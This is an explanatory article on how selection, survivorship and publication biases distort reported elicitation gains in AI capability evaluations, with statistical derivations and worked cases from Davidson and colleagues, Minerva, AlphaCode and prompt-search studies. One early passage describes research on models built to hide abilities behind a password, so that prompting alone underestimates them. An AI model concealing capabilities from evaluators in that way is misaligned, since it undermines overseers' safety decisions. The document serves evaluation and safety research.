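# Selection and survivorship bias in published reports of elicitation gains

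## What elicitation gains are and how reports of them are filtered

Elicitation means getting an already trained AI model to show its abilities while changing the model only slightly or not at all. A tester may write a prompt that breaks a problem into steps, connect the model to a web browser or a command line, have it produce many answers and pick the best, or briefly train it further (light fine-tuning). *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from the evaluation bodies of nine countries and the European Union, describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing abilities after training so that testers can measure them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's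 initial training.

An elicitation gain is the rise in a model's score when one elicitation method replaces a stated baseline. Suppose a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, has 200 programming problems. Given each problem as a bare prompt, a model solves 80 of them, or 40%. Testers then let the same model run its code and search the manuals, and it solves 110, or 55%. The elicitation gain over the bare prompt is 15 percentage points. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, and it would be only 5 points if measured against a careful prompt with worked examples that scored 50%.

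A scaffold, or harness, is the program that carries a model's commands to the tools, returns the results and starts the next step. A model's score can depend heavily on the scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. The largest gap between scaffolds for any one model was 28 points, after Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software defect. When those runs were counted as failures, the gap was 14 points.

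A seed is the number that starts the random choices in a run. Researchers often use the word for the run itself, so "five seeds" means five repetitions. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, saw large differences between runs with identical agents and prompts, so if each method is run only once, part of a 15-point gain may be luck.

Hidden headroom is the further performance a model could reach with better elicitation than the evaluator used. If an untried method would raise the example model's score to 70%, testers who stopped at 55% have missed 15 percentage points. Normally nobody knows the higher figure. *The Elicitation Game* avoided this problem by building models with known abilities hidden behind a password, then trying to elicit those abilities without it. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning elicited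 the ability of the most resistant model, so a tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

### Past gains as a reference class

Evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, before its developer releases it, but elicitation continues after release. METR recommends measuring what a model could do with plausible enhancement, partly because thieves or users of an openly released model can modify it, and partly because many people will try many approaches on a widely available model. Evaluators can't try all of these modifications and approaches in advance, so they usually rely on a reference class, a set of similar past cases. They look at how much people improved earlier models after release and assume that the new one can be improved by about as much.

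The assumption about how much outsiders will raise a model's score can determine whether the model gets extra safeguards. Suppose a developer has promised them for any model that could reach 60% on a test of network intrusion, and its evaluators get 52%. If outsiders typically added 12 points to earlier models' scores, the projected score is 64% and the developer adds the safeguards. If they typically added 3, the projected score is 55% and the developer releases the model without them.

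Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) argued for this kind of allowance in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They treated a measured dangerous capability as a lower bound and proposed a "safety buffer", under which protective measures start below the capability level that causes concern. They also expressed gains from different benchmarks in one unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match the benefit of an enhancement. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2025, gave a similar range, five to twenty times, as a reason to take elicitation seriously. METR has also used past gains to suggest a safety margin.

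It is often unclear how developers turn such figures into a margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 25% for its explanation of how its capability assessments account for later enhancements. The reviewers had to infer the purpose of the developer's "safety buffer".

### Three quantities that readers confuse

Suppose twenty teams each try one method on the model that scored 40%. Fourteen see no change, four gain 5 points each, one gains 10 and one gains 15. The average gain per attempt is 2.25 points, which is a fair estimate of the gain from another similar attempt.

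The best gain anyone could find is at least 15 points, and it may be 30 if a method outside the twenty works better. The best possible gain is the main concern when thousands of people will keep trying and those who succeed can share what they learn.

The gain on the dangerous task itself is a separate quantity again, because the teams measured programming and the evaluator is worried about network intrusion. Many enhancements are narrow. Davidson and colleagues point out that teaching a model to use a calculator helps only with arithmetic. But the gain could also be larger on the dangerous task. METR has suggested that dangerous tasks may be less similar to the tasks developers already optimise for, which would leave more easy improvements to find.

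If the fourteen failures go unreported, the six remaining reports average 7.5 points, more than three times the true average per attempt, while the best gain found is still 15. Omitting the failures biases the estimate of the average gain but not the estimate of the largest gain, so the direction of the bias from each filter below depends on which quantity is being estimated.

### Six filters between an idea and a citation

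A gain can enter a reference class only after someone has thought of the method, so gains from methods not yet invented are missing from the record. The stock of methods keeps growing. Researchers have improved on step-by-step prompting several times since it appeared, and Davidson and colleagues note that some enhancements start to work only when models are large enough. The missing methods lower the apparent best gain but don't affect the average gain per attempt, because nobody has attempted them.

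Somebody must then try the method, which takes money, labour and access. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They compared the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of general ability. The median paper used a model 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Few papers gave a test date, so the auditors estimated most dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. Because the audit excluded papers that only develop a prompting technique, it is evidence of how little testing reaches the newest models but does not directly measure how often elicitation succeeds. Untried combinations of method and model also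 lower the apparent best gain. They may raise the apparent average, because researchers try what they expect to work, and the methods they skip probably include many that would fail.

Early failures are also filtered out. Researchers tend to drop a method that shows nothing in a first trial, often before running a full test. Losing these cases raises the apparent average gain. Some of the dropped methods would have worked with another week of tuning, and losing those lowers the apparent best gain. Luck also lets some bad methods through, because a useless prompt run with a lucky seed looks like a small success, which encourages the researcher to continue.

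Measurement is the next filter. Users who find a way to get much better work out of a model seldom test it against a baseline, so most of these gains go unmeasured. Even published methods can be hard to measure: Davidson and colleagues lacked the data to calculate a compute-equivalent gain for two of the three scaffolding methods in their summary. A saturated benchmark, on which scores are already near the maximum, also hides gains. These problems make headroom look smaller, but poor measurement can just as easily make it look larger, most obviously when testers adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts that among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Davidson and colleagues add that authors may choose benchmarks that favor their method, and are more likely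 to include a comparison with extra training compute when the comparison suits them.

Results at both ends of the range go unpublished. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists reasons that failures stay private: journals reject negative results, writing them up takes time from other work, and few people cite them. The best figures on how much is lost come from other fields. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports a comparison in psychology in which 96% of standard papers had positive results, compared with 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. Suppression may not explain the whole difference, since researchers may choose the second format for riskier hypotheses. The same article cites a review of 82 papers on machine learning for the equations of fluid flow, in which 93% claimed to beat traditional methods and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.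 Neither study concerns elicitation, but the incentives are much the same, and leaving out failures makes the average gain look larger.

Some successes also go unreported at this stage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said that it keeps the details of its methods confidential and aims to publish only a select portion of its results. Its researchers share both negative and positive results with one another, so the institute has a fuller record than the public does. Commercial developers have their own reasons to withhold results, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of what these developers know from internal evaluations remains undisclosed. Withholding a success lowers the apparent best gain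 and usually the apparent average.

Citation is the last filter. *MetaLead* (2026) reports that all existing leaderboard datasets, which collect scores from papers into rankings, include only the best-performing results. Their readers don't see the variations that failed, even where the original paper reported them. Qualifications also get lost. Davidson and colleagues wrote that they lacked high confidence in each individual estimate, but "five to twenty times" is easier to repeat without that warning. Citation mostly raises the apparent average gain, though a large gain in an obscure paper can also go uncited.

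### Selection, survivorship, the file drawer and selective reporting

Selection bias is the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from cases that differ from it systematically. It can make the average gain look larger or smaller than it is. Survivorship bias is the form of selection bias in which people judge all attempts by those that succeeded well enough to be seen, and it always makes the average gain look larger. Readers who underestimate gains because some successes are kept secret are misled by selection bias, but not by survivorship bias.

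The file drawer is the set of attempts that researchers never published, usually because they showed little or no gain. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites work from 2014 that linked selective reporting to a file drawer of null and negative results. Selective reporting within a paper is harder to spot, because the paper is still published. Researchers may have tried five benchmarks and reported three, or run ten seeds and reported only the best.

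Selective reporting and publication bias need separate checks. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a large review of machine-learning papers, checked for selective reporting by counting how many papers gave results for quality only, compute use only, both or neither. It checked for publication bias by comparing the share of improvements in papers from named journals and conferences with the share in preprints. That comparison still misses attempts that nobody wrote up, because preprints are also papers that somebody thought worth posting.

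### Does the record overstate or understate headroom?

One view holds that published gains overstate how much hidden capability models have, because failed attempts at elicitation go unpublished. An evaluator who reads ten papers reporting ten gains learns little about how often elicitation works without knowing how many attempts were made. Lucky seeds, weak baselines and tuning on the test questions also inflate the gains that are published. On this view, an evaluator who adds the typical published gain to a new model's score adds too much, and the developer may delay or restrict a model that posed no danger.

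The opposing view is based on the methods that people never tried or never disclosed. A small team tests a model for a few weeks before release, but many people may work on it for years afterward. An attacker needs only one method that works and loses little when others fail. People who know the strongest methods often have commercial or security reasons to keep them secret. METR's own attempts to improve an OpenAI model brought only a modest gain, but it still wrote that it expected "substantial headroom to remain".

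People who hold the two views can accept every published number and still choose different safety margins. They disagree about how many failures and undisclosed successes there are for each published report, and about whether a margin should cover the average attempt or the best one.

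## How selection inflates an average gain, and what it does to the best gain

With a few assumptions, we can calculate how much unpublished failures inflate the average gain. Suppose every attempt has the same true gain, each team measures it with random error, and teams publish only estimates above a fixed threshold. The published average then exceeds the true gain by an amount that depends on the size of the error and on how far the threshold lies above the true gain.

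### Publishing only gains above a threshold

Let μ (mu) be the true gain in percentage points. A team's estimate of μ varies with the random choices in the model's answers and with the questions that happen to be in the test. The typical size of this variation is the standard error, σ (sigma). Assume that the estimates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with its centre at μ and a standard deviation of σ. If teams publish only estimates above a threshold c, the average published gain is

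μ + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ) / σ.

The number a is the distance from the true gain up to the threshold, in standard errors. The standard bell curve has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its height at a is φ(a), and the share of its area to the left of a is Φ(a), so 1 − Φ(a) is the share of attempts that teams publish.

The formula can be derived by writing each estimate as μ + σz, where z is a random draw from the standard bell curve. An estimate passes the threshold when z is greater than a. The average of the passing draws is the integral of z × φ(z) from a upward, divided by the share that pass. Since the slope of the bell curve at z is −z × φ(z), that integral is φ(a). The average passing draw is therefore φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), and multiplying by σ and adding μ gives the published average.

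If the standard error is 4 points, the conventional threshold for statistical significance is 7.84 points, or 1.96 standard errors above zero.

| True gain (points) | Share of attempts published | Average published gain (points) | Attempts behind ten published reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 9.4 | 400 |
| 3 | 11% | 9.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 17% | 10.0 | 59 |

A useless method has a published average of 9.4 points, and a method that adds 4 points has one of 10.0. Individual published gains would vary around the average by 1.4 to 1.8 points, so the mean of ten reports has an error of about half a point, and a reader could hardly tell the two methods apart. The number of attempts is far more informative. If ten reports came from 88 attempts, 11% were published, which puts the threshold 1.21 standard errors above the true gain. The threshold is 7.84 points and the standard error is 4, so the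 true gain is 7.84 − 1.21 × 4, or about 3 points.

Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, used the same integral to prove that studies selected for finding a large effect in either direction always overstate its size on average. The overstatement grows with the noise and the selection threshold, and shrinks as the true effect grows. A journal that demands stronger evidence therefore publishes fewer false discoveries but exaggerates the effects it does publish more.

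Real journals don't apply one exact cut-off, but medical journals come close. When van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from medical papers published between 1976 and 2019, they found strikingly few within two standard errors of zero. Researchers usually measure the resulting inflation with the exaggeration ratio, the factor by which significant results overstate the true effect on average. In the table it is 3.3 for a true gain of 3 points and 2.5 for a true gain of 4 points. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) gives a ratio of 2.9 for a clinical trial with a typical chance of detecting its effect.

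Error bars don't correct for selection. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of studies, but only if nobody selects which results to report. In the example, if the true gain were 3 points, only 78% of the published intervals would contain it. If the true gain were zero, none would, because a result is published only if its interval excludes zero.

A harmful method can also look useful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) considers AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scores higher than the last, so the threshold is a measured gain of zero. A rewrite that lowers the true score by exactly one standard error still passes 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain is too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors. With a standard error of 4 points, a rewrite that lowers the true score by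 4 points would, if kept, be recorded as a gain of about 2 points on average.

So far every method has had the same true gain. If true gains differ, the methods that pass the threshold also tend to be better than average. Suppose true gains average 1 point with a standard deviation of 3, and the standard error is still 4. Teams would publish about 9% of attempts, with an average reported gain of 10.1 points. The true gain of those published methods would average 4.3 points, which is less than half the reported figure but about four times the average across all methods.

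### The best of several noisy runs

Even without selection by journals, a researcher can inflate a result by trying several prompts and reporting the best score. Suppose the prompts are equally good and the measured scores differ only by luck. The best of k scores is below x only if all k scores are. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, in standard units, the probability of this is Φ(x)^k. From this distribution, the best score is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value for two tries, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

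If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score among ten equally good prompts will be too high by about 7.7 points (1.54 × 5) on average. Chance alone produces this standard deviation on a 100-question test if the model has a 50% chance of getting each question right. Measured variation between runs differs between benchmarks, and the excess is proportional to it. Rerunning the winning prompt and reporting only the new score removes the excess on average.

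The error in a reported gain also depends on how many tries the baseline had. If the new method had ten tries and the baseline had one, the gain is overstated by the full 7.7 points. The two errors cancel on average if both had ten tries and their scores were equally noisy. A paper that describes weeks of work on a new scaffold but only one run of the old one has probably given the new scaffold more tries.

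The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best one can then win without luck. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recalculates the expected disappointment, which is the expected gap between the winner's estimated and true value, and finds that it falls as the true values move apart. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest case, in which three options are all worth zero and the best estimate averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero.

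### Measurements on language model benchmarks

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck contributes to the top scores on 14 public leaderboards. Each leaderboard entry is a model, often combined with a scaffold. They start with a table of every entry's results on every task, draw a random sample of tasks with repeats allowed, and rank the entries again on that sample. They then measure how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set. They average this excess over 5,000 samples and scale it to the size of the full test. The result is their estimate of the winner's luck, which they subtract from the leader's score.

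Each sample has 268 tasks, deliberately fewer than the test's 500. With full-size samples, the correction would be too small because small gaps between nearly tied entries, which are partly luck, would count as real differences in ability.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, two of the 173 entries were tied for first at 79.2% in February 2026. Correcting for luck lowers both to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated 0.9 points of luck. Across the 14 leaderboards, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest were on tests with only 50 tasks. The luck in a top score falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

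Some of these entries pair the same model with different scaffolds, and readers may take the difference in their scores for an elicitation gain. Sonar's agent, one of the two leaders, ran Claude Opus 4.5. A simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, scored 76.8% with the same model at a high effort setting, 2.4 points lower. Xu and colleagues placed both in a leading group of 13 entries that 500 tasks are too few to rank. The difference is therefore weak evidence that one scaffold elicits more than the other.

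They checked the correction in two ways. First, they picked the leader on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Second, they ran simulations in which they knew the true scores, and the correction reduced the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The correction can subtract too much when one entry is clearly ahead. With two simulated models 10 points apart, the winner's score was overstated by less than 0.01 points, but the correction subtracted 0.18.

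These corrections account only for luck in the choice of tasks. Xu and colleagues used one recorded set of answers per entry and warned that selective reporting and repeated submissions can add more bias.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the search for a good prompt. In one simulation, every candidate prompt had the same true accuracy, about 60%, and the test had 500 questions. The best of three prompts scored 1.5 points above its true accuracy, and the best of fifty scored 4.0 points above. When two identical systems were compared, one after trying fifty prompts and the other after trying three, the one that had tried fifty scored higher 94% of the time.

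The proposed remedy, SIREN, begins once the search is over and the list of candidate prompts is fixed. It needs questions the search did not use. The evaluator randomly splits these in half, uses one half to decide how much weight each prompt gets, and scores the weighted mixture on the other half. The reported score is the average over several random splits. In the simulation, the remaining bias was at most 0.4 points.

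Zhang and colleagues also applied SIREN to eleven open-weight models answering mathematics and law questions. Across four combinations of subject and search method, the best prompt's score exceeded the SIREN reference by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. Most of that gap is probably not luck, because the reference is close to the average of all the candidates, and the best prompt may beat that average by being better. At the setting they used, a prompt that scores 30% gets only about 5% more weight in the reference than one that scores 25%. When they compared the winner's score with its performance on fresh questions, the average error was only 0.22 points.

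Much larger errors appear when an automated search reuses a small set of questions. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a program that rewrites a prompt based on the model's mistakes and keeps the version that scores best on a validation set. They measured the real gain on 600 separate questions. With 16 validation questions, the validation score showed a gain of 38.8 points on a question-classification task where the real gain was 19.2. On a task of sorting banking queries, it showed a gain of 18.8 points where the real gain was 1.2, and on school mathematics it showed a gain of 6.2 points for a prompt that was slightly worse than the original. With 256 validation questions, the two figures differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so these errors do not apply to their published results.

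Hu and Tang found the same pattern in a pre-registered experiment with simpler search loops. The final score on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Testing the first and last prompts on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by 5.7 points.

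Luck adds about a point to the top score on a leaderboard with several hundred tasks, and can add more than ten points when researchers search on a few dozen questions and report the score from the same questions. Published elicitation gains come from both kinds of work, so a reader needs to know how many questions were used and whether the reported score comes from questions not used in the search.

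### The best true gain across many attempts

The best true gain may be large even if most attempts fail. Suppose again that the true gains of different methods follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 3. The multipliers for the best of several noisy runs apply here too, but the differences between methods are now real. The expected best of 100 independent methods is 1 + 2.51 × 3, or about 8.5 points.

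A literature with these properties would look discouraging, because about 37 of the 100 methods would lower the score and 91 would fall short of a 5-point gain. Including every failure would correctly lower the estimated average gain to 1 point, but the expected best gain would still be 8.5 points. If every method had a true gain of exactly 1 point, the best of the 100 would also be 1 point. Headroom therefore depends on how much the methods' true gains differ, which can't be determined from either the average gain or the share of failures on its own.

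That spread is hard to measure because noise looks like variation between methods. If each gain is measured with a standard error of 4 points, the measured gains have a standard deviation of 5, the square root of 3² + 4². An evaluator who mistakes all of this for real variation would expect a best gain of 1 + 2.51 × 5, or about 13.5 points, which is 5 points too high.

| Independent methods tried | Expected best true gain | Expected best measured gain | Expected true gain of the method that measured best |
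|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 6.8 |

The last column is lower than the first column of gains because the method with the highest score is often not the best method. On average, the fraction of its lead over the other methods that is real equals the true variance divided by the total variance, which here is 9 / 25, or 36%. A team that retests the published winner among 100 methods would expect to find a gain of 5.5 points and might correctly conclude that the original report of 13.5 was mostly luck, but one of the 99 methods that scored lower would probably be better. Retesting only the winners therefore corrects their overstated scores but still understates the headroom.

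Hu and Tang used real prompt rewrites to test how well the ratio of true to total variance predicts the share of the winner's measured lead that remains on new questions. When candidates were compared on 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead over the others remained, depending on the model and task. The predicted share was off by an average of 6 percentage points when they assumed the effects followed a bell curve, and by 3 points when they used the actual distribution of effects.

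With repeated runs, an evaluator can estimate the noise separately and subtract its variance from the total. Here, 25 − 16 = 9, so the true standard deviation is 3. The expected best of 100 is sensitive to the noise estimate. It would be about 10 points if the evaluator estimated the standard error at 3.5 points, and 6.5 if they estimated it at 4.5.

Published gains alone are a poor basis for this calculation. In the example with a threshold of 7.84, they would have a mean of 10.1 points and a standard deviation of only 2.0, because almost all gains below the threshold go unpublished. Putting these figures into the formula would give an expected best of about 15 points. This counts the selection twice, first in the mean of the published gains and again in the multiplier for the best of 100.

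### When attempts resemble each other

The figure of 8.5 points assumes that the methods' true gains are unrelated, but many attempts are closely related. If 100 attempts consist of ten variants each of ten ideas, and variants of the same idea do equally well, the expected best is that of ten methods, 5.6 points. More generally, if the true gains of any two methods have a correlation of ρ (rho), the standard deviation in the formula is multiplied by the square root of 1 − ρ. The expected best of 100 is then 6.3 points with a correlation of 0.5, and 4.4 with a correlation of 0.8.

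Gains from different methods can also be correlated because of the model being tested. Most methods will help a model that performed far below its ability in its original test, but few will help one that was already near its limit. This correlation lowers the expected best gain averaged over all models but increases the differences between models. With a correlation of 0.5, a model whose shared component is two standard deviations above the average has an expected best gain of about 10.6 points. A safety margin based on the typical model would be too small for that model.

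Measurement errors can also be correlated, with a different result. When all candidates answer the same questions, an easy set raises every score and gives no candidate an advantage. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the best of three candidates looked 1.5 points too good and the best of fifty looked 4.0 points too good. If the scores had been fully independent with the same noise, those figures would have been 1.9 and 4.9.

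An error in the baseline is more harmful because it affects every gain. If the baseline run scored 5 points too low by chance, all ten methods compared with it will appear 5 points better than they are. Averaging the ten gains does not remove the error, and neither does choosing a different winner. In Hu and Tang's experiments, roughly half of the error variance in a measured gain was common to all the rewrites compared with the same starting prompt. Papers that copy a baseline score from an earlier paper also copy its error.

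### Gains that don't follow a bell curve

Hu and Tang are among the few who have measured the true effect of every attempt in a series, including the failures. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped a lot. With one recent small model, the first round of rewriting produced 90% to 112% of the final gain, which was 37 to 39 points on the question-classification task. In their main experiments with older models, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the previous version. On average, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, and a few caused catastrophic drops.

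A bell curve fits such data badly. Most of the spread comes from large losses, which don't indicate how large the best gain could be, so the formula for the best of many results would overestimate it. When Hu and Tang started the newer model from an already competent prompt, 45% of rewrites improved its sorting of banking queries, but only 5% did so by more than 2 points. They tested prompt rewriting with small models and did not test coding or agent tasks, where adding a tool might change performance much more than rewording a prompt does.

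A test's maximum score also limits the largest possible gain. The model already got 95% right on the school mathematics test, so no method could add more than 5 points, however many people tried.

In the opposite case, most methods in a field do almost nothing and a rare one helps a great deal. Suppose one method in a hundred adds 31 points and the rest add 0.7 each. The mean is still 1 point and the standard deviation is still 3, as in the earlier example, but the expected best of 100 attempts is about 20 points instead of 8.5. That 20 is an average over a 63% chance that somebody finds the 31-point method and a 37% chance that nobody does and the best gain is 0.7.

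A team that tried twenty methods on such a model would have an 82% chance of missing the good one. In that case, even perfect measurements would show twenty identical gains of 0.7 points, and both the average and the spread would suggest that almost no headroom remained. Publishing all twenty results would not correct that impression, because the team never tried the good method.

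## Reviews that pool published gains

Evaluators seldom know how many methods people have tried on a model or how much the results varied, so they tend to use a typical gain from a review of published papers. Davidson and colleagues reported in a December 2023 survey that most enhancements are worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and several methods needed no fine-tuning.

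### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues defined the calculation in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of an equally large training run with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step is the hard one, because a model of exactly the right size rarely exists. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments. They looked for papers in which a small enhanced model outscored a larger plain one. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) wrote 100 solutions to each word problem, and a fine-tuned copy picked the most convincing. This combination beat a version with 175 billion parameters that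 had only ordinary fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26. Where a paper gave scores for several model sizes, they could also fit a line to the scores and read C′ from it.

Comparing models in this way favours large gains. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so each was eight or nine times the size of the next smaller one. A method equivalent to doubling compute would not usually make a PaLM model outperform the next larger one, so the comparison would give no lower bound on that method's gain.

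The survey covered five types of enhancement: giving models tools such as a web browser or a calculator, changing the prompt, adding a scaffold, generating many solutions and choosing among them, and improving the data for fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues aimed for a broadly representative set of examples and used one paper for each. On each benchmark they kept the highest ratio from any eligible pair of models, unless they had a reason to reject it, and they reported only the tasks they considered most representative. Some of their other rules tended to lower the reported gains, such as using the strongest baseline when a paper had several plain ones. But all 16 entries in their summary improved performance on at least one benchmark.

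### Minerva and the slope of the line

Google built Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on scientific papers, after cleaning them in a way that preserved the mathematical notation. Davidson and colleagues fitted lines to PaLM's scores on four benchmarks and estimated these compute-equivalent gains:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
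| OCWCourses (university problems) | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science and mathematics) | 5 | 12 |

In majority voting, the model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer.

The fitted lines explain the enormous range. If a benchmark score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in training compute, an enhancement that adds g points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(g/s). When g is 15 points, the gain is 10 if s is 15, 1,000 if s is 5, and a million billion if s is 1. A very high figure can therefore mean that the enhancement works well or that extra training barely helps on that test. Minerva's fine-tuning was equivalent to 3.2 tenfold increases in training compute on MATH and 0.7 on MMLU-STEM. The first number is less than five times the second, but the compute-equivalent gain on MATH is 340 times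 the gain on MMLU-STEM.

Small errors in the slope have the same effect. LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible sequences of actions, scored 71 on a question-answering test where a simpler agent scored 32. Davidson and colleagues estimated the slope from two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differed by 15 points in score and by a factor of about ten in training compute. By that estimate, the gain from LATS was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. A 10-point difference between the two models would have given about 7,900, and a 20-point difference would have given about 90. Davidson and colleagues called the estimate very uncertain, and in their summary they used a figure of "more than 10" from a programming test.

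They also considered some of the Minerva figures implausibly high. For fine-tuning alone, the summary gives a factor of more than 67 for "math benchmarks" and about 5 for "STEM benchmarks". The first figure is well supported, because the 8-billion-parameter Minerva outscored the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on both MATH and OCWCourses. But it does not apply to the school word problems in GSM8k, a mathematics test that the summary counts under STEM.

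### InstructGPT and AlphaCode

OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, then training it further to produce answers that human judges preferred. The two stages took about 0.3% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions by multiplying the gains from the two stages. The first stage helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and the second helped more than a 130-fold increase. The largest GPT-3 model in the comparison was about 130 times the size of the smallest, so no two models in the data differed in size by a factor of 3,900.

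The score was how often human judges preferred a model's answers, and the second stage trained the model to raise that rate. Davidson and colleagues called the measure overly optimistic for that reason. On many other language tests, InstructGPT showed little or no improvement over GPT-3. On the three where it improved most, its smallest version beat the largest GPT-3, a gain of more than a factor of 130. The estimated gain from the same enhancement therefore ranged from nothing to a factor of thousands, depending on the test.

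The published results for AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, include components that didn't help, which is rare. DeepMind added six components, one at a time, to a model with about a billion parameters. After each addition, it measured the share of problems solved with 1,000 candidate programs per problem.

| Component added | Problems solved | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | |
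| Masked language modelling | 6.6% | −0.1 |
| Tempering | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Tags and ratings | 6.8% | −0.9 |
| Value conditioning | 10.6% | +3.8 |
| GOLD | 12.4% | +1.8 |
| Clustering | 12.2% | −0.2 |

The first five additions change how the model learns from its training examples. The sixth, clustering, groups candidate programs that behave alike and submits one from each of the ten largest groups. Three of the six additions coincided with a slightly lower score. Some of these changes may be noise, and a component might do better if added in a different order or tested with more candidates. The average change across all six was 0.9 points, but the three increases averaged 2.2. If the developers had reported only those three, a reader would have overestimated the average gain per component by a factor of more than two.

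The summary lists all six components as one entry with a compute-equivalent gain of about 6, because a 300-million-parameter model with all of them solved 7.5% of the problems, more than the plain billion-parameter model. That figure fairly describes the package but is a poor guide to what the next component would add.

### A second estimate for chain of thought

Davidson and colleagues cautioned that the highest figures may come from benchmarks on which extra training compute improves performance little, and may not carry over to other datasets. They were able to check one method, chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Their summary lists a gain of more than 9 "on many benchmarks" for it. That estimate relies on the paper that introduced the method, which tested it on PaLM. The largest PaLM model was trained on too little data for its size,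 so it was weaker than it should have been for its compute, which exaggerates the gain from prompting.

In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with data from Lanham and colleagues' study of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. On seven of the eight datasets, the gain was between 1.2 and 2, with a median of 1.4. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions called AQuA, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downward. Chain of thought helped most on this dataset, but the formula gave 0.05, which Davidson and colleagues called meaningless because it would equate the prompt with cutting training compute by a factor of twenty.

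The original estimate may still be right for its own tests, despite the lower estimates. The new datasets had fewer mathematical and symbolic problems, where chain of thought helps most, and each line was based on only two model sizes. But Lanham and colleagues weren't promoting the method and had no obvious reason to choose datasets that favored it, and with their data the gain fell from more than 9 to less than 2.

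### Does pooling cancel the errors?

Davidson and colleagues defended their overall conclusion by arguing that "many uncertain estimates can still be informative in aggregate". This is true when the errors are random, since some estimates will be too high and others too low, but not when an error pushes every estimate the same way.

Suppose the typical enhancement is worth a factor of 2, but selection of methods, benchmarks and baselines multiplies every published figure by 4, and each figure also has a random error of about a factor of 3 in either direction. Averaging 13 such estimates, the number in the survey, on a logarithmic scale would give about 8. The random error would shrink by the square root of 13, giving a 95% range of roughly 4 to 15, well above the true value of 2. Adding another hundred papers of the same kind would narrow the range around 8, making readers more confident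 in an estimate that is four times too high.

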